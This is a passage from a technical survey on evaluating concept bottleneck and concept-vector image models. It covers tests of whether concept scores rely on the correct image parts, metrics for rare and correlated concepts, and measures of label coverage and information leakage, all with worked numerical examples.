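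Alshami and colleagues use 24,067 PartImageNet images with 158 classes and 40 parts. They also use Pascal-Part, which adds part masks to an older collection of everyday photographs. Many of these photographs show several objects, so a "tail" score could come from the wrong animal. To avoid this, they keep only the 4,737 photographs with a single labelled object, which leaves 20 classes and 89 parts. They treat left and right parts as separate concepts. Yan and colleagues merge left and right parts and use only 12 classes and 34 parts, so results from the two versions of Pascal-Part are not directly comparable.

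The parts vary greatly in size. In Pascal-Part, an eyebrow covers about 0.1% of the image on average and the foliage of a potted plant about 30%. In PartImageNet, parts range from 0.5% for a car's side mirror to 32% for its body.

### Three tests

The first test uses a concept map, which shows how strongly each place in the image supports the concept. The tester finds the map's peak and measures its distance from the labelled part. PCK, short for percentage of correct keypoints, is

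PCK = (pairs whose peak is close enough to the part) ÷ (all image–concept pairs tested)

Saralajew and colleagues count a peak as a hit if it is less than 0.15 of the image's width from the labelled point, or about 34 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Suppose the labelled wing point is at (120, 135) and the "black wing" map peaks at (100, 120). The distance is √(20² + 15²) = 25 pixels, so this pair is a hit. If the map peaks on the head at (60, 55), the distance is 100 pixels and the pair is a miss. With 42 hits in 100 pairs, PCK is 0.42. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so randomly placed peaks would give a PCK of about 0.07.

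The second test, the energy pointing game (EPG), needs a mask. An attribution method first estimates how much each pixel contributed to the concept score. Then

EPG = (positive attribution inside the mask) ÷ (positive attribution in the whole image)

If the attribution for "beak" adds up to 50 over the whole picture and 10 of that falls inside the beak's mask, the EPG score is 20%. The score also depends on the mask's size. If the mask covers 5% of the picture, an attribution map spread evenly over the whole picture would score 5%.

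The third test hides the part, then a control region, and compares how far the concept score falls:

contrast = (fall when the part is hidden) − (fall when the control region is hidden)

Suppose blurring the beak lowers a "black beak" score from 0.90 to 0.50, and blurring an equal area of wing lowers it from 0.90 to 0.82. The contrast, or difference between the two drops, is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. If both blurs lowered the score by 0.40, the contrast would be zero, and the drop from blurring the beak would not be evidence that the score depends on the beak.

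### Maps judged by eye

Early studies judged the maps by eye instead of scoring them. Besides the SCDB tests described earlier, Lucieri and colleagues mapped CAVs from a network that predicts gender from CelebA faces, but they had no masks to score these maps against. The maps for "sideburns" covered beards generally, and those for "goatee" and "mustache" rarely differed. A network can predict gender without distinguishing between types of facial hair.

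In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues did the same for CBMs on CUB, using saliency maps, a gradient-based kind of attribution. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods used to make them. Both models had predicted these concepts correctly. One was an independent CBM, so joint training can't be the only cause.

Their study also includes knee X-rays, but all the saliency maps in the paper show birds. They also suspected that saliency methods might be unsuitable for concept models. The study is best read as an early warning, because a few maps can't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the saliency method.

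### Limiting each score to a small patch

Saralajew and colleagues avoided this doubt in their October 2026 audit by changing the network. They used BagNet, in which every feature depends on one small square of the image. The model compares each square with the concept and takes the best match as the concept score. A tester can therefore trace the score to a single square without an attribution method.

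They trained such models with three patch sizes, using only CUB's class-level concept labels, and compared them with a ResNet50, whose features can depend on most or all of the image. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's concept scores to see how well the scores identify the species.

| Area behind each feature | Species accuracy from the concept scores | Concept accuracy |
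|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

With patches of 33 pixels, about a seventh of the image's width, the scores identify the species only slightly better than the workers' answers do (37.5%). Much of the extra information in the ordinary network's scores therefore seems to come from outside the part a concept names.

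The direction of this result is more convincing than its exact size. Small patches also exclude legitimate evidence, such as a pattern across the whole wing, which probably explains part of the fall in concept accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues add that switching from ResNet50 to BagNet may change more than the patch size.

Training a model to predict species can also restore information to its concept scores. When the 33-pixel model was trained on species and concepts together, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

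### The head stands in for the wing

The class-level model got 90.4% of the concepts right even with small patches, which is higher than the roughly 82% agreement between the two kinds of CUB label. Saralajew and colleagues measured PCK to find out which patches the model used, testing one 33-pixel model trained on class-level labels and another trained on the workers' answers for each photograph.

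| Part that the concept describes | PCK, class-level labels | PCK, instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The class-level model mostly predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is often the easiest way to tell the species, and when all photographs of a species share one concept list, knowing the species is enough to predict the tail's colour. Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because the recorded tail colour then varies between photographs with similar heads.

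Hidden parts can't explain the misses, because the test includes only parts visible in the photograph. It also includes only concepts that the model predicted as present and that a worker had marked as present with some certainty. For tails and legs, the class-level model scored below the roughly 0.07 expected from a random peak, so its peaks were systematically elsewhere. Instance-level labels hardly helped with legs, which are thin and often near the edge of the bird.

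A second check compares concepts that share a description, such as "black wing" and "black crown". It measures how often the peak for one concept is closer to its own part than to the other's. The class-level model scored 0.519 and the instance-level model 0.569, where chance is 0.5. Better labels evidently help, but even the instance-level model does not locate concepts well.

### Blurring the part

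PCK works here because each score comes from one patch. An ordinary CBM or CEM has no such patch, so Saralajew and colleagues also ran a blurring test, which needs only the concept score. They compared the class-level BagNet model with a CEM.

| Model | Fall when the part is blurred | Contrast with a random region | Species prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, scores from −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.355 | 29.1% |
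| CEM, scores from 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

The two models use different scales and image preparation, so the rows can't be compared directly. In the second row, blurring the correct part lowered the CEM's score by only 0.034, and blurring a random region lowered it by half as much. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in almost a fifth of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would not see why.

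The CEM's vectors probably explain this. A linear classifier named the species correctly 69.7% of the time when fitted to the CEM's concept scores and 75.0% when fitted to its vectors, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself. The second half of the model evidently uses information that is missing from the scores, and a blur can change that information while the scores stay nearly the same.

The BagNet model's average also combines very different results for the head and other parts. Scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 when the head was blurred, but scores for concepts of other parts fell by only 0.135 when their own part was blurred. This agrees with the PCK results.

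There are two reasons to be cautious about the figure of 0.034. First, a probability near 1 barely changes even when the evidence for it weakens. A network computes a raw score, or logit, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. If the logit halves from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953. Second, many of CUB's concepts are colours, and a black wing is still roughly black after blurring, so a colour score might change little even if it is based on the right part of the image.

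Yan and colleagues ran a test that avoids both problems. They replaced the correct part with the average colour of the rest of the picture and measured the change in the logit, then did the same for control areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. Removing the correct part lowered a CEM's score more than removing the controls did in 67.7% of cases on CUB and 53.8% on CelebA. A score that ignored the part would be expected to give about 50%. The CEM's bird scores therefore depend somewhat on the correct part, and its face scores hardly at all.

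Hiding part of a photograph always makes it look unnatural. Lucieri and colleagues, who used black patches, acknowledge that the altered pictures differ from the training data. Hiding a control region corrects for this only if it disturbs the network about as much as hiding the target region does, and a flat patch over a bird's face may disturb the network more than the same patch over its flank. Rendered datasets such as FunnyBirds avoid this problem.

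### Attribution inside the mask

Alshami and colleagues chose the energy pointing game for CBM-Bench partly because hiding parts of an image can introduce such artefacts. They applied three attribution methods to the six models from their SUB test. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, Input×Gradient scores each pixel, and Guided Grad-CAM combines a coarse map with a fine one.

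The second column below gives the average share of the image that the masks cover, calculated from the published mask sizes. A map spread evenly over the image would score about this value.

| Dataset | Evenly spread map | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 12% | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

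Most of these models predict at least 95% of the concepts correctly, but on Pascal-Part their attribution maps are hardly more concentrated on the correct part than an evenly spread map. A map covering the whole object would usually do better. Separate labels for left and right make the task harder, because a "left eye" map that highlights both eyes equally loses half its score.

CUB's results look much better, but probably because the test accepts any part of the bird. The mask sizes published for CUB are those of whole birds. If the test used those masks, it would count a "black wing" map that highlights the head as correct, and the score would measure only whether the map highlights the bird.

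The choice of attribution method changes the scores considerably and can reverse the order of the models. On Pascal-Part, MCBM scores lowest of the six models with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but highest with Input×Gradient. On CUB, the Input×Gradient ranking has almost no correlation with either of the other two (−0.03). All three methods indicate weak grounding on the two sets with part masks, but the scores vary too much between methods to show which model is best grounded.

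### Training with the regions

If location labels can reveal poor grounding, a model can also learn from them. Yan and colleagues do this in their evidence-aligned CBM, which makes one map per concept and uses its average as the concept score. Besides the usual concept and task labels, training has three aims:

1. The features inside the labelled region should match that concept better than any other.
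2. The map should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
3. Disturbing the region should lower the concept score more than disturbing a control region does.

The model needs regions only during training. CUB has no part masks, so Yan and colleagues drew a square around the point marking each part. The squares were sized from 12% of the bird's length for an eye to 32% for a wing. For CelebA, they used the face masks.

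They measured location with a looser variant of PCK. A map counts as a hit if a 90 × 90 pixel window centred on its peak touches the labelled region or, on CUB, contains the labelled point.

| Dataset | Best of 12 other models | Without regions | Regions for 5% of images | Regions for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 56.2% | 17.8% | 81.7% | 98.4% |
| CelebA | 91.3% | 64.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
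| Pascal-Part | 59.5% | 35.6% | 86.1% | 89.7% |

The window covers 16% of the image, so a peak beside the right part often counts as correct. This makes the CelebA figures less impressive, because most face parts are large or close together. The gain on CUB is more convincing, and it requires labelling only 5% of the training images, or 200 photographs.

Locating the concepts better did not make the predictions more accurate. On CUB, species accuracy was 85.9% with regions and 86.2% without, and concept predictions were about as good either way. A test of accuracy alone would not have distinguished a model whose peaks were near the right part 18% of the time from one whose peaks were there 98% of the time.

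Yan and colleagues also trained the model with different combinations of the three aims. On CUB, the first two aims alone gave 98.2% hits. But removing the part from the picture lowered the score more than the controls did in only 66.6% of cases, almost the same as without any region training (66.3%). Adding the third aim raised this to 96.1%. A map can therefore peak in the right place while the score still depends on something else, because the features at one location in a large network can carry information from the rest of the image. PCK and the energy pointing game can't detect this in an ordinary network, so testers should also hide the part.

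The model has an advantage in these tests because its training included a similar task. Yan and colleagues used blur and noise for training but a flat colour for testing, so the result is not just memorisation of one kind of patch. The method also depends on the underlying network. With an older network that produces a coarser map, hits on CUB fell to 76.2% and species accuracy fell to 54.3%, compared with a species accuracy of 68.9% for the best of the other models.

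### Concepts without a region

None of these tests works for a concept that has no particular place in the image. Saralajew and colleagues leave out a bird's size, overall shape and main colour. Yan and colleagues do the same, which removes 34 of CUB's 312 attributes. For CelebA, they exclude "bald", "blurry" and "young". They still train on the labels for these concepts but leave them out of the location scores.

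The exclusion is sometimes debatable. Lucieri and colleagues' maps for "bald" highlighted the forehead and bare scalp, so a tester could reasonably draw a region for it. A region for "young" is harder to draw because skin, hair and face shape may all contribute. "Smiling" falls in between, because a smile also shows in the cheeks and around the eyes, and a tester who marks only the mouth would count some sensible evidence as a mistake.

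The synthetic datasets dSprites and 3dshapes offer another way to test a size score. Both contain pairs of images that differ only in the size of the object, so a tester can check whether the "large" score changes between the two images while the other concept scores stay the same.

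## Class balance and correlated concepts

Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs and 50 of them show a mustache, a base rate of 5%. A model that always predicts "absent" is right on 950 photographs, so its concept accuracy is 95%, although it can't detect mustaches. A second model detects 30 of the 50 mustaches but also predicts a mustache in 95 photographs without one. It is right on only 885 photographs, so its accuracy is 88.5%.

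### Measures that allow for the base rate

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the "present" images and its accuracy on the "absent" ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP ÷ P + TN ÷ N)

P and N are the numbers of images labelled present and absent, and TP and TN are how many of each the model gets right. The model that always answers "absent" scores ½ × (0 + 1) = 50%, and the other model scores ½ × (0.6 + 0.9) = 75%. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) derives the same measure by weighting each positive image by 1/(2P) and each negative one by 1/(2N). The result estimates accuracy on a balanced set, so a tester can correct for the base rate without discarding or repeating images.

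Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off between "present" and "absent", but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. The ROC curve plots the share of positives a model finds against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. Neither share depends on the base rate. However, a model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. In the example, the second model flags 125 photographs, of which only 30 show a mustache, a precision of 24%.

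Average precision measures this directly. It ranks the images by concept score, calculates the precision at each true positive, and averages the results. A random ranking scores roughly the base rate, so 0.30 is far above chance for a 5% concept and below chance for a 50% one. Normalised average precision makes concepts comparable by calculating precision as if each had the same number of positives, M:

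normalised precision = R × M ÷ (R × M + F)

R is the share of positives found and F is the number of false alarms. Suppose one concept has 50 positives and another has 200, and a model finds 60% of the positives for each, with 95 false alarms per concept. Plain precision is 24% for the rarer concept and 56% for the other. With M = 100 in place of the actual number of positives, precision is 39% for both.

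| Comparison | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two models' present-or-absent answers | Balanced accuracy |
| Two models' scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off | AUC |
| Two models' ability to pick out images of one rare concept | Average precision |
| Concepts with different base rates | Normalised average precision |

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) uses normalised average precision to compare how well linear classifiers learn CUB's 112 concepts and its 200 species from the same pretrained network's features. On average, the classifiers learned the species much better than the concepts. Plain average precision would have favoured the concepts, because a typical concept is present in about 10% of photographs and a species in 0.5%.

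*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, is not generally better than AUC when positives are rare, although many researchers prefer it in that case. This metric can also favour improvements in subgroups where the label is more common, which for redness in SkinCon would mean light skin.

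Balanced accuracy can also hide differences between subgroups. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) warns that the largest or easiest subgroup within a class can dominate the class's score. If 90 of 100 photographs labelled "redness" show light skin, a model that detects redness in 90% of those and 30% of the other ten still detects it in 84% overall. A second estimate that gives small subgroups more weight would reveal the gap.

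### How many positives a CAV needs

A rare concept also leaves few images for fitting a CAV. Daneshjou and colleagues saw no further gain beyond about 50 examples, and *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60. Testing the CAV requires separate positives, because its accuracy on the images used to fit it would be misleadingly high. The table assumes that 60% of the positives go to fitting and 40% to testing.

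| Base rate | Positives for fitting and testing in a set of 2,000 images | Images needed for 60 and 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 and 400 | 200 |
| 5% | 60 and 40 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 12 and 8 | 10,000 |
| 0.15% ("blue" in SkinCon) | 2 and 1 | about 65,000 |

When a concept has 8 positive test images, a single image changes recall by 12.5 percentage points. *Overlooked Factors* fits linear models to every concept with more than 10 positives, but compares CAVs only for the 32 concepts with a base rate of at least 1%. Label errors, such as those among CelebA's "bald" photographs, further reduce the number of usable positives.

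Negative examples are easier to get, since a tester can draw random images from any large collection. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) keep the concept images fixed and prove that the CAV's variance between repeated fits falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. But the direction the CAV converges to still depends on the concept images, so adding thousands of random faces can't correct for a set of ten unrepresentative mustache images.

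The TCAV score may stay unstable even when the CAV is stable, and *α-TCAV* (2026) also distinguishes between the two kinds of stability. When S(x) is close to zero, a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the sign of S(x) and so change the score. Wenkmann and Garreau show that averaging the score over s separate fits makes its variance fall as 1/s.

### Dropping, reweighting and resampling

The simplest remedy is to drop the rare concepts, as Koh and colleagues did with knee findings absent from at least 95% of the X-rays. Such filters removed 8 of 18 concepts from the knee set, 200 of 312 from CUB and 26 of 48 from SkinCon. Keeping only concepts present in about half the images, as in the CelebA task with eight attributes, removes 32 of 40. Testing on fewer concepts is easier, but it cannot detect failures on the dropped ones, and in medicine a rare sign may be the most important.

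Reweighting keeps every concept and increases the training loss for mistakes on the rare positives. *DF-CBM* (2026), a CBM for detecting faked faces, weights each concept's positives by the ratio of negative to positive labels. At a base rate of 5% the weight is 19, so 50 positives count as much as 950 negatives. According to *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), weighting by inverse frequency optimises balanced accuracy when data are unlimited. In the networks it studies, the benefit appears early in training, so a tester may have to stop early to keep it.

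The cost is that concept scores no longer work as probabilities. With a weight of w, the ideal score for an image whose true probability is p becomes

w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p)

With w = 19, an image that has a 20% chance of showing a mustache scores 0.83. A person reading the explanation would take that as near-certainty unless the tester converts the score back. Each photograph wrongly labelled "present" also counts 19 times.

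Resampling balances a concept by dropping or repeating images. Cutting the 1,000 photographs to 50 with mustaches and 50 without discards 90% of the data, while using each mustache photograph 19 times adds no new faces. Both methods also change how common other concepts are. About 4% of CelebA's training images are labelled "mustache", and nearly all of those are also labelled "male". If 40% of the whole set is labelled "male", balancing the "mustache" label raises that share to about 69%.

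Researchers who use a generator, such as the robot program by Skirzyński and colleagues, don't have to choose between losing concepts and repeating images. But the task must be synthetic, and the frequencies they choose may not match any real population.

### When one concept predicts another

Balancing each concept separately does not stop a model from using one concept to predict another. Suppose 1,000 bird photographs have these labels:

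| | Yellow belly | No yellow belly |
|---|---|---|
| **Yellow breast** | a = 180 | b = 20 |
| **No yellow breast** | c = 20 | d = 780 |

The correlation between two binary concepts is

φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

φ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither concept helps predict the other. Here φ is 140,000 ÷ 160,000 = 0.875. A model that detects only yellow breasts and gives the same answer for bellies gets 96% of the bellies right. Its balanced accuracy is 94%, so correcting for the base rate barely lowers the score. But the model is wrong about the belly on all 40 birds that have only one of the two features.

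Resampling can strengthen such links. In the CelebA example, balancing the mustaches raises φ between "mustache" and "male" from 0.25 to about 0.67.

A model can also combine several cues. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* considers a model that is given the correct values of some concepts and predicts another from them, without using the part of the image that shows that concept. Suppose there are s cues, each of which occurs in at least a share β of images and gives the right value for the unknown concept with probability at least 1 − α. The paper's bound on the error is α + (1 − β)ˢ, where the second term is the chance that no cue is present, assuming that the cues occur independently. With ten cues that are 98% reliable and each occur in 30% of images, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 5%.

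### Rendered scenes and traffic signs

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher tested what networks do with correlated concepts. They rendered 10,000 scenes, each with two to four solid objects of random colour, size and material. They used six concepts, one for the presence of each shape: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). These "3D shapes" scenes are not the 3dshapes dataset.

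They first varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and tested the networks on scenes where the two shapes were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus did not fall. Accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, and with less training data it fell at lower correlations. If two concepts with correlation φ are each present in half the images, (1 − φ) ÷ 2 of the images show one without the other. At φ = 0.9 that is 5%, so a smaller training set contains few of them.

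They then trained networks on all 15 pairs of shapes with a correlation of 1, meaning that the two shapes were always both present or both absent. Four of the pairs show the range of results:

| Pair | Accuracy on the first shape | Accuracy on the second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

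Usually the network learned the more distinctive shape and used it for both answers. This would produce a figure of about 43% or 44%, because if a test scene has two, three or four different shapes chosen at random, a given pair is both present or both absent in about 44% of scenes. Accuracy on other concepts also fell. When cube and torus were linked, accuracy on cylinders fell to 77%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned.

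A network trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89 learned the icosphere poorly, but its accuracy looked fine on an ordinary test set with the same correlation. Three other checks revealed the problem: removing the icosphere from the scene, checking whether a saliency map peaked on it, and measuring accuracy separately on scenes with only one of the two shapes.

Heidemann and colleagues tried two remedies. Training a separate network for each concept mostly helped with the unrelated shapes, raising cylinder accuracy by 21 points when cubes and tori were correlated, but it did not solve the problem for the correlated pair. Giving more weight to scenes with only one of the two correlated shapes did help the pair. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% and cube accuracy from 75.6% to 83.2%. This weighting is impossible at a correlation of 1, because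 no scene contains only one of the two shapes.

For real photographs, the researchers measured existing correlations instead of varying them. They assigned 43 concepts, such as colours, digits and symbols, to 43 classes of German traffic sign. Only 18 of the 903 concept pairs had the images needed for a comparison. The digits 1 and 2 were the most correlated of these pairs, at 0.64. When they erased the 1 from a sign, neither digit's score changed much, but erasing the 2 changed both scores.

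On CUB, balanced accuracy was lower on photographs that show only one of two strongly correlated concepts, such as yellow breast and yellow belly. This comparison may understate the problem, because a network that recognises the species can also classify the concepts in these photographs correctly.

Heidemann and colleagues also edited a CUB photograph to remove the bird's bill. The network still predicted three bill concepts with high confidence, and two of them even after the whole head was removed. This test used only one photograph, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* reports a similar result for the test set. Masking the part that a concept describes changed a CBM's score by 0.113 on average, and masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107.

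### Playing cards and chest X-rays

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, asked whether better data could prevent this. They made pictures of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the type of poker hand as the task label. Each of the three versions has 10,000 pictures:

- **Random cards** draws from all 52 cards without any pattern. The cards are uncorrelated, but the hands are very unbalanced, with 5,191 training pictures of the lowest hand and 20 of a straight flush.
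- **Poker cards** balances the hands, with about 1,170 training pictures of a straight flush. Only 48 sets of three cards make that hand, so some cards now appear together more often.
- **Class-level cards** uses one fixed set of three cards for each of six hands, with 11 different cards in total. The two and four of hearts, for example, appear only together.

The researchers traced each concept score back to the pixels and measured what share of the positive evidence lay on the correct card. Evidence spread evenly over the three cards would give 33%. They also calculated an impurity score, which compares how well the concept scores predict one another with how well the true labels predict one another. A score of 0 means there is no difference.

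| Version | Concept accuracy | Positive evidence on the right card | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | mostly 70–80% | 0.21 |
| Poker cards | 99.91% | mostly 70–80% | 0.19 |
| Class-level cards | 99.99% | low for most cards | 0.26 |

The version with the highest concept accuracy had the worst grounding. A CBM can evidently learn to rely on the right card when the cards appear in many combinations, and the mild correlations in the poker version did no visible harm. However, the comparison does not show that correlation caused the poor grounding, because the class-level version also has fewer concepts and only six combinations, which a network could memorise.

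The chest X-ray results are less clear. Furby and colleagues compared CheXpert's usual labels with altered versions. In these, every image with three findings got the most common combination of three, and images with four or five findings were relabelled in the same way. With these shared labels, the saliency maps for all the findings highlighted much the same area. With the usual labels the maps differed, but for every finding, under 40% of the positive evidence was inside the regions radiologists had outlined. For lung opacity, the shared labels did better. Furby and colleagues suggest that a network using one area for every finding will score well on any finding located there. The shared labels were often wrong for the individual image, so the results reflect the effects of label errors as well as correlation.

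### Later evidence

The June 2025 version of *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* supports the argument for varied combinations. It measures how far a concept's score can differ between two images with the same label for that concept, where 0 is ideal. This difference shrank as the training data included more combinations. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 on pictures of simple shapes and to 0.14 on both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

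The same paper also shows that uncorrelated data doesn't guarantee that a concept's score depends only on that concept's region. In its pictures of triangles and squares, the shape at one position gives no information about the shape at another, and every network reached perfect concept accuracy. Yet the most damaging changes found by searching outside a concept's region could move the concept's score by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. This is a severe test, because ordinary photographs would rarely contain such changes.

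CAVs have the same problem with correlated concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, 2025) fitted a CAV for each CelebA attribute and found that the CAVs for "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" pointed in similar directions. A test that moves the activations towards one of these concepts therefore moves them towards the others too. To study this with known correlations, Erogullari and colleagues rendered FunnyBirds images in which each beak had a 70% chance of appearing with a particular tail.

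The remedy penalizes CAVs that are not perpendicular to one another. On both datasets, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept about as well as before. But the network may not use these perpendicular directions. If a network treats smiles and raised cheeks as nearly the same thing, a description of that network should include the overlap.

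The separate-network remedy from 2023 was the worst of all the models at detecting the new attributes in SUB's realistic pictures. Bader and colleagues suggest that CBMs in general may fail on SUB because the training data contain too few combinations of attributes, a shortage that separate networks cannot fix.

### When using a correlation is legitimate

Concepts in real images are related, and people use those relations. Raman and colleagues criticise concept models for failing to represent links such as the one between grey wings and grey tails. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that ignoring such links makes a model less trustworthy, because related concepts provide useful context. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that it may also force a person to correct several related concepts one by one. A model that represents the link can update the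 tail when someone corrects the wing.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* replies that a concept score should reflect whether the concept is present, and that a score based on other features becomes unreliable when those features change. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the score. A good guess about a hidden tail helps to identify the bird, but not to understand what the model detected in the photograph.

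A model should also rely less on the correlation when the concept itself is visible. In the example of 1,000 birds, 90% of those with a yellow breast have a yellow belly, so a score of 0.9 for "yellow belly" is justified when the image shows only the breast. If the belly is visible and looks white, and this appearance is 99 times more likely when the belly is not yellow, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 99, and the score should drop to about 0.08. A model that still outputs 0.9 is relying on the correlation and ignoring the visible belly.

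Even a model that weighs the evidence properly depends on the correlation staying the same. Raman and colleagues mention that patients with lung lesions also tend to have support devices, such as tubes. That link may help the model at the hospital that supplied the training images, but at a screening clinic where few patients have tubes, a "lung lesion" score that relies on them would miss lesions.

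## Label coverage, realism and the choice of dataset

Accurate, well-balanced concept labels can still leave out information the task requires. For example, a bird dataset might not label body size, which separates ravens from crows.

### Accuracy from the true concepts alone

Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs each of foxes, wolves, cars and sailing boats, and three concepts: "animal head", "car body" and "sail". Foxes and wolves have the same labels, (1, 0, 0). A classifier that receives only the true concepts can name every car and boat, but the best it can do with the 200 animals is to answer "fox" every time. That gives 300 right answers out of 400, or 75%. For any dataset, the limit is

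highest possible accuracy = (images in the largest class for each combination of concept values, added up) ÷ (all images)

Adding the concept "animal tail" would make the list longer without raising the limit if the tails of both the foxes and the wolves are visible. Adding "red fur" would raise the limit to 100% if all the foxes are red and none of the wolves are.

On a real dataset, a tester can estimate coverage by training a classifier on the true concept labels, without the images, and measuring its accuracy on new examples. The 37.5% accuracy for the workers' answers on CUB is one such estimate. Designers can also reduce coverage on purpose, as in the CelebA task that hides two of its eight attributes.

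Yeh and colleagues proposed a related score in 2020, called completeness, which compares the concepts with a reference predictor. A simple way to make such a comparison is

(accuracy from concepts − chance) ÷ (accuracy of an ordinary network − chance)

If an ordinary network named 95% of the foxes, wolves, cars and boats correctly, the result would be (75 − 25) ÷ (95 − 25) = 0.71. Espinosa Zarlenga uses mutual information to define the ideal case, in which a concept list is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero. This means that someone who knows the concepts C learns almost nothing more about the task label Y from the image X.

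### Forty parts for 158 classes

Coverage is very low in PartImageNet. A classifier that Alshami and colleagues trained on its true part labels named the right class for only about 12% of images. An ordinary network reached 77%, so the score above is about 0.15. For CUB, the score is about 0.5, based on the workers' answers and the 73% that an ordinary network reached in the same benchmark.

Eight well-chosen yes-or-no concepts could tell PartImageNet's 158 classes apart, since they have 256 combinations. Its 40 concepts do worse because they are parts such as "quadruped head", "quadruped tail" and "car body", which fall into just 11 groups: quadrupeds, bipeds, fish, birds, snakes, reptiles, cars, bicycles, boats, aeroplanes and bottles. If the classes were equally common, a classifier given only the group would be right for 11 in 158 images, or 7%. The rest of the 12% probably comes from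 unequal class sizes and from which parts are visible, since some animals are more often photographed with their tails showing.

Alshami and colleagues trained the same six kinds of model as in their SUB test on this set, CUB and Pascal-Part.

| Model | Passed to the second half | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CBM | yes or no | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| SCBM, amortised | yes or no | 73% | 10% | 70% |
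| SCBM, global | yes or no | 73% | 10% | 52% |
| CBM | graded scores | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| CEM | vectors | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| MCBM | graded scores | 74% | 72% | 83% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 73% | 77% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, all six models predicted 98% or 99% of the concepts correctly. The three yes-or-no models came close to 12% task accuracy, the most that the true labels allow. The other three scored about 60 points higher, so most of their task accuracy must come from information that the part labels do not contain. Even MCBM, which is trained with a penalty on leakage, reached 72%.

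### Measuring the leakage

The benchmark measures this extra information with a score that Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call concepts-task leakage (CTL). For each concept,

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] ÷ H(y))

The numerator is the concept's task leakage, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the task label y. With four equally common classes, H(y) is 2 bits. The true label for "animal head" separates foxes and wolves from cars and boats, which gives 1 bit of information about y. If the model's score is 0.99 for every fox, 0.95 for every wolf and 0.02 for everything else, the score also separates foxes from wolves and gives 1.5 bits. The CTL is then (1.5 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25.

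Alshami and colleagues average this over all concepts. The yes-or-no models leaked almost nothing on any of the three datasets, and the others leaked more on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part than on CUB. Giving concept errors more weight in training reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on CUB.

CTL measures one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only appears when a classifier combines several concept scores. Parisini and colleagues add a second measure for inter-concept leakage. Both measures are estimates, and mutual information is especially hard to estimate for the long vectors of a CEM. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a way to check such measures with synthetic data. The task label in this data depends on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term, and the designer sets how much information goes into each. A sound measure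 should rise as the designer adds leakage.

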